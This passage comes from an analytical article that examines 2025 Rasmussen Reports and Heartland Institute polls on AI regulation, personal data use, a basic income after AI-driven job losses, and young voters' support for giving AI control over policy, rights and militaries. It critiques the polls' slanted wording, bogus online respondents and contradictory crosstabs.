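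Respondents heard a reason for the law but none against it, such as the cost of complying or the difficulty of deciding when an AI system is neutral. YouGov tested the effect of one-sided reasons by randomly assigning Britons one of three questions about whether to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. With neutral wording, 20% wanted to leave and 48% to stay. When the question presented leaving as a way to control who enters the country, 38% agreed with leaving. When it presented staying as a way to protect human rights, 61% agreed with staying.

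Support for the favoured side was therefore 18 and 13 points higher in the slanted versions, which gave one-sided reasons. Some of that increase came from the format, because only the slanted versions asked people to agree or disagree. In a separate YouGov experiment about help for Ukraine, the agree-or-disagree format added just 5 to 7 points.

If the Heartland wording inflated support for the law by 18 points, 59% would still favour it under neutral wording. The British result is only a rough guide to how Americans respond to questions about AI, but the Program for Public Consultation (2025) also found broad support for regulation after showing respondents arguments for and against each of several AI policies. According to the University of Maryland, 74% favoured requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI systems that make decisions, including 77% of Republicans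 and 76% of Democrats. This policy is different from the one Heartland asked about.

It is less clear what Heartland's law would require. The Constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains the government, not private companies. One supporter might want a chatbot that never refuses a political request, while another might want to stop an employer's AI from penalizing applicants for their religion. In Rasmussen Reports' release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kendal takes the result as support for objective, neutral systems "designed more like calculators", but the question did not mention neutrality.

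Support for free speech in AI rules also weakens when voters have to weigh it against something else. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of voters. FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reports that 77% thought free speech should be the government's main priority in AI laws, but 74% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech, so at least 51% must have held both views. When voters had to choose between protecting free speech and stopping deceptive content, only 47% chose free speech, while 37% chose stopping deceptive content. Rasmussen Reports and Heartland did not ask voters to choose between the two.

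### Control and personal data

The pollsters next asked a more balanced question, whether over the next decade AI would "be used more to empower individuals or to control them". Of those polled, 42% expected control, 33% expected empowerment and 25% were not sure. Men were almost evenly divided, with 41% expecting empowerment and 39% control, but more women expected control than empowerment, by 45% to 26%.

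Question order may have affected these answers, because the question came directly after the one about "serious concerns". In a 2008 Pew Research Center experiment, 88% of people who had just rated President George W. Bush were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. In the Heartland survey, a shift of 5 points from "control" to "empower" would eliminate the lead for "control".

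The fourth question was about letting AI systems use "health records, financial data, and other personal data" if that gave AI a better chance of curing diseases and solving other problems. Of the likely voters surveyed, 51% supported this and 35% opposed it. Because the margin of error is 3 points, the result doesn't establish that a majority of all likely voters agreed. The question also combines kinds of data that people may view differently, so a voter who would share an X-ray but not a bank statement couldn't answer it accurately.

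Here too the wording includes a benefit but no risk, such as a leak of medical records. Mentioning a risk can greatly change the answers. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% favoured military action in Iraq to remove Saddam Hussein, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A possible data leak is much less serious than war casualties, but even a modest drop in support could remove the narrow majority for data access.

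The 42% who fear control and the 51% who would allow access to personal data could be entirely different people, since the two figures add up to less than 100%. The two results therefore don't necessarily contradict each other. Sex accounts for some of the difference. Men were more likely than women to support data access (61% to 41%), and women were more likely to expect control.

### A basic income if jobs disappear

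The last AI question opened with the statement that "many economists" expect AI to wipe out millions of jobs within ten years. The pollsters then asked whether, in that case, respondents would support a program that taxed big technology companies and gave every American enough for basic necessities. Of the respondents, 62% supported the idea, 22% opposed it and 16% were not sure.

In the Rasmussen Reports release, McPherrin called the result "a stunning development". He cited the 60% of conservatives who supported what he called a "socialistic" program as evidence that fear of AI was changing long-held beliefs. However, one survey can't show that beliefs have changed, and this one asked what the government should do if millions of people lost their jobs. A voter could oppose a basic income today and still want one in that situation. McPherrin and Kendal acknowledge in The Western Journal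 that the question presented the payment as a response to job losses.

The same respondents' answers about socialism also count against McPherrin's interpretation. Among conservatives, 84% considered a free-market system better and 7% preferred socialism. Since 60% of conservatives supported the payment, at least 44% must have both preferred free markets and supported it. In the whole sample, 60% of people who preferred free markets supported the payment, and they made up roughly seven in ten of its supporters.

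These voters may see no conflict between a market economy and government payments. McPherrin and Kendal write favourably of Alaska's yearly dividend to residents and of the negative income tax, a top-up for low earners that the free-market economist Milton Friedman proposed. They consider both more limited than a basic income and less harmful to the incentive to work. The pollsters did not ask voters to compare these alternatives.

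The wording probably increased support. It cited economists who expect job losses but none who don't, named food and housing as benefits, and said large companies would pay. It left out the drawbacks that McPherrin and Kendal themselves emphasize, including weaker incentives to work and the possibility that technology companies would move jobs abroad. It also avoided the term "universal basic income", and labels can affect answers. Pew Research Center notes that far more people support increasing "assistance to the poor" than increasing "welfare".

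If the wording had as large an effect as in YouGov's treaty experiment, support would fall from 62% to between 44% and 49% with neutral wording. The majority for a basic income is therefore less certain than the majority for the constitutional-rights law. The pollsters could have tested this by asking half the sample whether the government should or should not provide a basic income. Because they didn't, it is unclear how many respondents support a basic income in general and how many support it only as emergency help.

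The favourable wording is surprising because Heartland opposes the policy. A high figure helps Heartland warn that socialism is gaining ground, but this does not show that anyone chose the wording for that purpose.

Careless answers could also have inflated conservatives' support for the payment. But even if all 21% of conservatives who rated communism favourably answered carelessly and supported the payment, excluding them would lower support among conservatives from 60% to 49%, still far above the 7% who preferred socialism.

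## The November 2025 survey of voters under 40

Six months after their first AI survey, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online from October 31 to November 2, 2025. They asked separately whether an advanced AI system should control most public policy, determine people's rights and command the world's largest militaries. The figure in the title of Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) is the share who supported AI control of most public policy. The stated margin of sampling error was 3 points.

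### One partner under two names

The release names Heartland's Glenn C. Haskins Emerging Issues Center as the partner, but the company's results page names StoppingSocialism.com, which is also a Heartland project. The site's editor-in-chief is Justin Haskins, who runs the institute's Socialism Research Center, according to his Simon & Schuster author page, *Justin Trask Haskins*. He hosts the project's podcast, *Stopping Socialism*, with Donald Kendal, the director of the Emerging Issues Center. Kendal was also one of the survey's primary authors, according to the institute's press release, *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025).

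Rasmussen Reports labels its release "Sponsored by The Heartland Institute". Heartland, which wrote the questions, presumably also paid Rasmussen, although Rasmussen usually says it pays for its own polls.

The same 1,496 people also answered questions about democratic socialism, and Rasmussen Reports published those results separately. The questions are numbered separately on each results page, so readers can't tell whether respondents were asked about socialism or AI first.

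### The three proposals

The first AI question mentioned progress in the technology and added that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of federal and state government officials". It then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", respondents would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions".

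The second question began with the statement that "many Americans are dissatisfied with the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court". Its proposal, on the same condition, was "to revise the Constitution" and let an advanced AI system decide which rights individuals and families have, "including rights related to speech, religious practices, government authority, and property".

The third began by mentioning wars "around the world, including in Ukraine". It then proposed putting an improved AI system in command of "all of the world's largest militaries" for the "express purpose" of reducing deaths from war. The full results come from Rasmussen Reports' published toplines.

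| Proposal | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls most public policy | 20% | 21% | 15% | 34% | 10% |
| AI determines people's rights | 15% | 21% | 18% | 38% | 9% |
| AI controls the largest militaries | 15% | 20% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

More respondents opposed than supported each proposal, by 49% to 41% on policy, 56% to 36% on rights and 56% to 35% on the military. Even the smallest lead, 8 points, exceeds its margin of sampling error of about 4.8 points. Strong opponents also far outnumbered strong supporters. The headline gives only the 41% support for the policy proposal, though the company reports the opposition to each proposal in the text below it.

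As in the May survey, the questions gave respondents only reasons to say yes. They did not mention that an AI system could make mistakes, or ask who would control it. The military question included the benefit of fewer deaths in war as part of the proposal, but that proposal still drew the least support of the three.

The question was also conditional on AI continuing to improve, so each respondent could imagine a different future system, perhaps one wiser and fairer than any politician. The 41% therefore doesn't measure support for handing power to the AI systems of 2025.

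Young voters have also told the company that they support radical changes unrelated to AI. In August 2025, it surveyed 1,201 likely voters of the same ages with StoppingSocialism.com. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines 2* (2025), 39% supported replacing Congress with a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery, which differs from the 41% for AI by less than the margin of error. In the same survey, 59% would let the United Nations oversee the Supreme Court and the presidency to protect Americans' rights, compared with the 36% who would later let AI determine those rights. Some of the support for AI lawmaking may therefore come from a general willingness to replace Congress, or from a tendency to agree with whatever the pollster proposes.

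### Where the release departs from the questions

Rasmussen Reports claims in its release that over a third of these voters "would let artificial intelligence replace the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court". But the proposal in the question is to revise the Constitution, not replace it. The question mentions the Supreme Court only in its opening line, about Americans' dissatisfaction, and does not specify what would happen to the Court.

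The company could reasonably argue that an AI system with the final word on rights would take over much of the Court's work, but respondents may not have made that inference. A voter might support the revision and still expect judges to apply whatever rights the AI system determined. The Constitution also sets up Congress, the presidency and the states' role in the federal system, and the question did not propose changing any of these.

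Heartland's own press release describes the proposals more carefully. It calls them "theoretical", quotes the list of rights and prints all three questions in full. The Rasmussen Reports release links to the wording but leaves out the condition that AI must first improve.

The release also differs slightly from the toplines, putting strong support for AI control of policy at 21% rather than 20% and strong opposition at 35% rather than 34%. Total support (41%) and total opposition (49%) are the same in both.

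Kendal said in the release that young people are so disillusioned with traditional institutions "that they are willing to hand control to artificial intelligence". He may be right, but two of the three questions introduced the idea of disillusionment in their wording, which included a statement that many Americans were unhappy with the government or the Constitution. The pollsters could have tested his explanation by asking respondents how much they trusted Congress and the courts, then comparing the answers with support for AI.

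### False answers in online polls

More seriously, some respondents may not have meant their answers. People who join online panels often earn money or other rewards for completing surveys, and some click through as quickly as they can. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) calls them "bogus respondents" and finds that they affect results most for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults. Pew's researchers aren't sure why, but some of these respondents may falsely claim to belong to those groups to get past screening questions.

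In an opt-in poll from December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew followed up in January 2024 by asking 5,140 adults five of the poll's questions, with identical wording and format. Pew had recruited these adults to its panel by mail from randomly selected home addresses. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed with the Holocaust statement. On abortion, 48% of young adults in the opt-in poll wanted it always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey.

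In an earlier experiment in February 2022, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic and 2% of everyone else. The true share is close to zero in every group. Pew also compared three opt-in samples with three randomly recruited panels on 16 yes-or-no questions about topics like smoking and Social Security. Young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were more likely than others to answer yes to ten or more, which almost nobody in the randomly recruited panels did.

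These findings are directly relevant to the November survey, which covered people under 40 and reported unusual opinions and large differences between ethnic groups. Rasmussen Reports' crosstabs show that 50% of Hispanics supported AI authority over rights, compared with 29% of whites. The gap was wider on AI control of policy, which 59% of Hispanics and 33% of whites supported.

A simple calculation shows how much false answers could matter. Suppose that *b* percent of a sample supports every proposal without thinking, and that *s* percent of the whole sample supports a particular one. Support among the sincere respondents is then

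100 × (*s* − *b*) / (100 − *b*).

If 12% of the November sample agreed with anything they were asked, the same as the share of young adults who claimed a submarine licence, sincere support for AI control of policy would be 33% instead of 41%. Answers to the Holocaust question suggest a higher rate, because about 17.5% of young respondents would have to agree with anything to raise a true figure of 3% to 20%. At that rate, sincere support for AI control of policy would be 28%.

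Applying the submarine figures to the ethnic groups has a larger effect. If 24% of Hispanics and 2% of whites answered falsely, sincere support for AI authority over rights would be 34% among Hispanics and 28% among whites, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to about 7.

Nobody knows whether these rates apply to the November survey. Pew studied online opt-in samples, whereas Rasmussen Reports also interviews by telephone and does not state how it recruits its panel. Rasmussen did not publish how many of the 1,496 respondents answered online, though the share was probably high because few people under 40 have a landline. It also did not publish how it checked for careless, duplicate or automated responses.

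The number of Hispanics interviewed is uncertain. The crosstabs list 224, exactly 15% of the sample, and the published sizes of the sex, age, race and party groups are also whole percentages, so these appear to be counts after weighting. If the company interviewed far fewer than 224 Hispanics and gave their answers more weight, the 50% figure is less precise than it would be with 224 interviews.

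Some of the difference between white voters and other groups may be real. False answers from people claiming to be Hispanic would not explain why support for AI authority over rights was also 46% among black voters and 44% among other minorities, and the Pew analysis does not single out those groups.

### Contradictory answers in the crosstabs

The November crosstabs also give reason to question some of the answers. Among voters who strongly approved of Trump's performance, 24% said they had voted for Harris a year earlier, compared with 15% of those who somewhat approved. Some Harris voters may have changed their minds, but it is odd that they made up a larger share of the strong approvers. Thirteen percent of Harris voters strongly approved of Trump, while only 5% of Trump voters strongly disapproved of him.

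Respondents who always picked the first answer could produce this pattern. The first answer was "strongly approve" in the question about Trump and Harris in the question about the 2024 vote. In the published results for the AI questions, "strongly support" is listed first. Among people who strongly approved of Trump, 39% strongly supported AI control of policy, about twice the share in the whole sample.

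About 88 people, or 6% of the sample, said both that they strongly approved of Trump and that they had voted for Harris. Some of them may have been sincere, and careless respondents who chose other answers would not be counted, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people answered carelessly.

The same habit could help explain the survey's most surprising result, that 55% of conservatives supported AI control of policy, compared with 45% of moderates and 28% of liberals. The question on ideology offered "very conservative" first. Party made much less difference, with 46% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats in support. In the crosstabs, 26% of the conservatives said they had voted for Harris. Some moderate or religious Democrats do call themselves conservative, so this doesn't prove that respondents answered carelessly, but the conservative figure needs confirmation from another survey.

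### A survey with a different method

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a Pew report. In June 2025, they asked 5,023 adults from the same randomly recruited panel as in the Holocaust experiment what role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Of those surveyed, 60% wanted it to have no role, 23% a small role and 4% a big one.

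Rasmussen Reports therefore found more support among young voters for letting AI control most policy than Pew found among all adults for giving it any role in governing. Age alone is unlikely to explain the difference. People under 40 make up more than a third of American adults, so even if everyone who wanted a big role for AI were under 40, they would make up only about 12% of that age group. Young likely voters might be more supportive than other young adults, but the gap between the two groups would have to be enormous for support to reach 41%.

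The wording could account for more of the gap. Pew did not ask respondents to imagine a better AI system or remind them that people were unhappy with politicians. Someone could reject any role for today's AI and still accept a much improved system in place of lawmakers they dislike.

Young adults in Pew's survey were not generally more optimistic about AI than older adults. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of those under 30 expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. Axios' *Gen Z loses faith in America* (2025) reported a Harvard poll of young adults in which 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects and 48% said the same of outsourcing. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes suspicion and fatalism about AI in a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34.

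### How commentators received the result

Conservative media treated the poll as a warning. ConservativeHQ's *The Scariest Poll We've Ever Seen For Conservatives* repeated the claim about replacing the Constitution and the Supreme Court. In The Blaze's *Almost half of Gen Z wants AI to run the government*, Kendal wrote that "most young Americans are open to an AI takeover", then cited the 41%. That figure is not a majority, and it includes people in their thirties, most of whom are too old for Generation Z. His headline is closer to the crosstabs, in which 48% of voters aged 18 to 24 and 53% of those aged 25 to 29 supported AI control of policy, compared with 27% of those aged 35 to 39.

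Chris Talgo, Heartland's editorial director, combined the AI results with those on socialism. In *Shock poll*, published by The Blaze, he wrote that many young Americans say they want an "AI-run socialist regime". The pollsters did not ask about such a regime, and liberals were the group least willing to give AI power.

The Washington Times (2025) sought outside opinions on the poll. Donald Critchlow, a historian at Arizona State University, thought it showed how naive many students are about AI, and the law professor Ronald Rychlak called the result "very concerning" for free speech. Ilya Shapiro, a constitutional lawyer at the Manhattan Institute, doubted that young voters would accept autonomous robots using lethal force without human involvement. The newspaper also relayed a claim that at least six in ten respondents opposed the proposals, but opposition was 49% on the policy question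 and 56% on the other two. Counting the undecided as opponents would give roughly six in ten.

Kendal told the newspaper that conservatives are more cynical about institutions and so more open to radical reform. But support for AI control of policy was 57% among voters who strongly approved of President Trump and 24% among those who strongly disapproved, the reverse of what we would expect if general discontent with the government drove that support. His explanation could still hold for conservatives who like Trump but distrust Congress or federal agencies.

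Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at Ashland University, argued that the poll reveals more about young people's dissatisfaction with human government than about their faith in technology. His interpretation fits the August result on abolishing Congress and the pessimism about AI in other surveys. But it depends on the respondents having answered sincerely, and the contradictions in the crosstabs give reason to doubt that some did.
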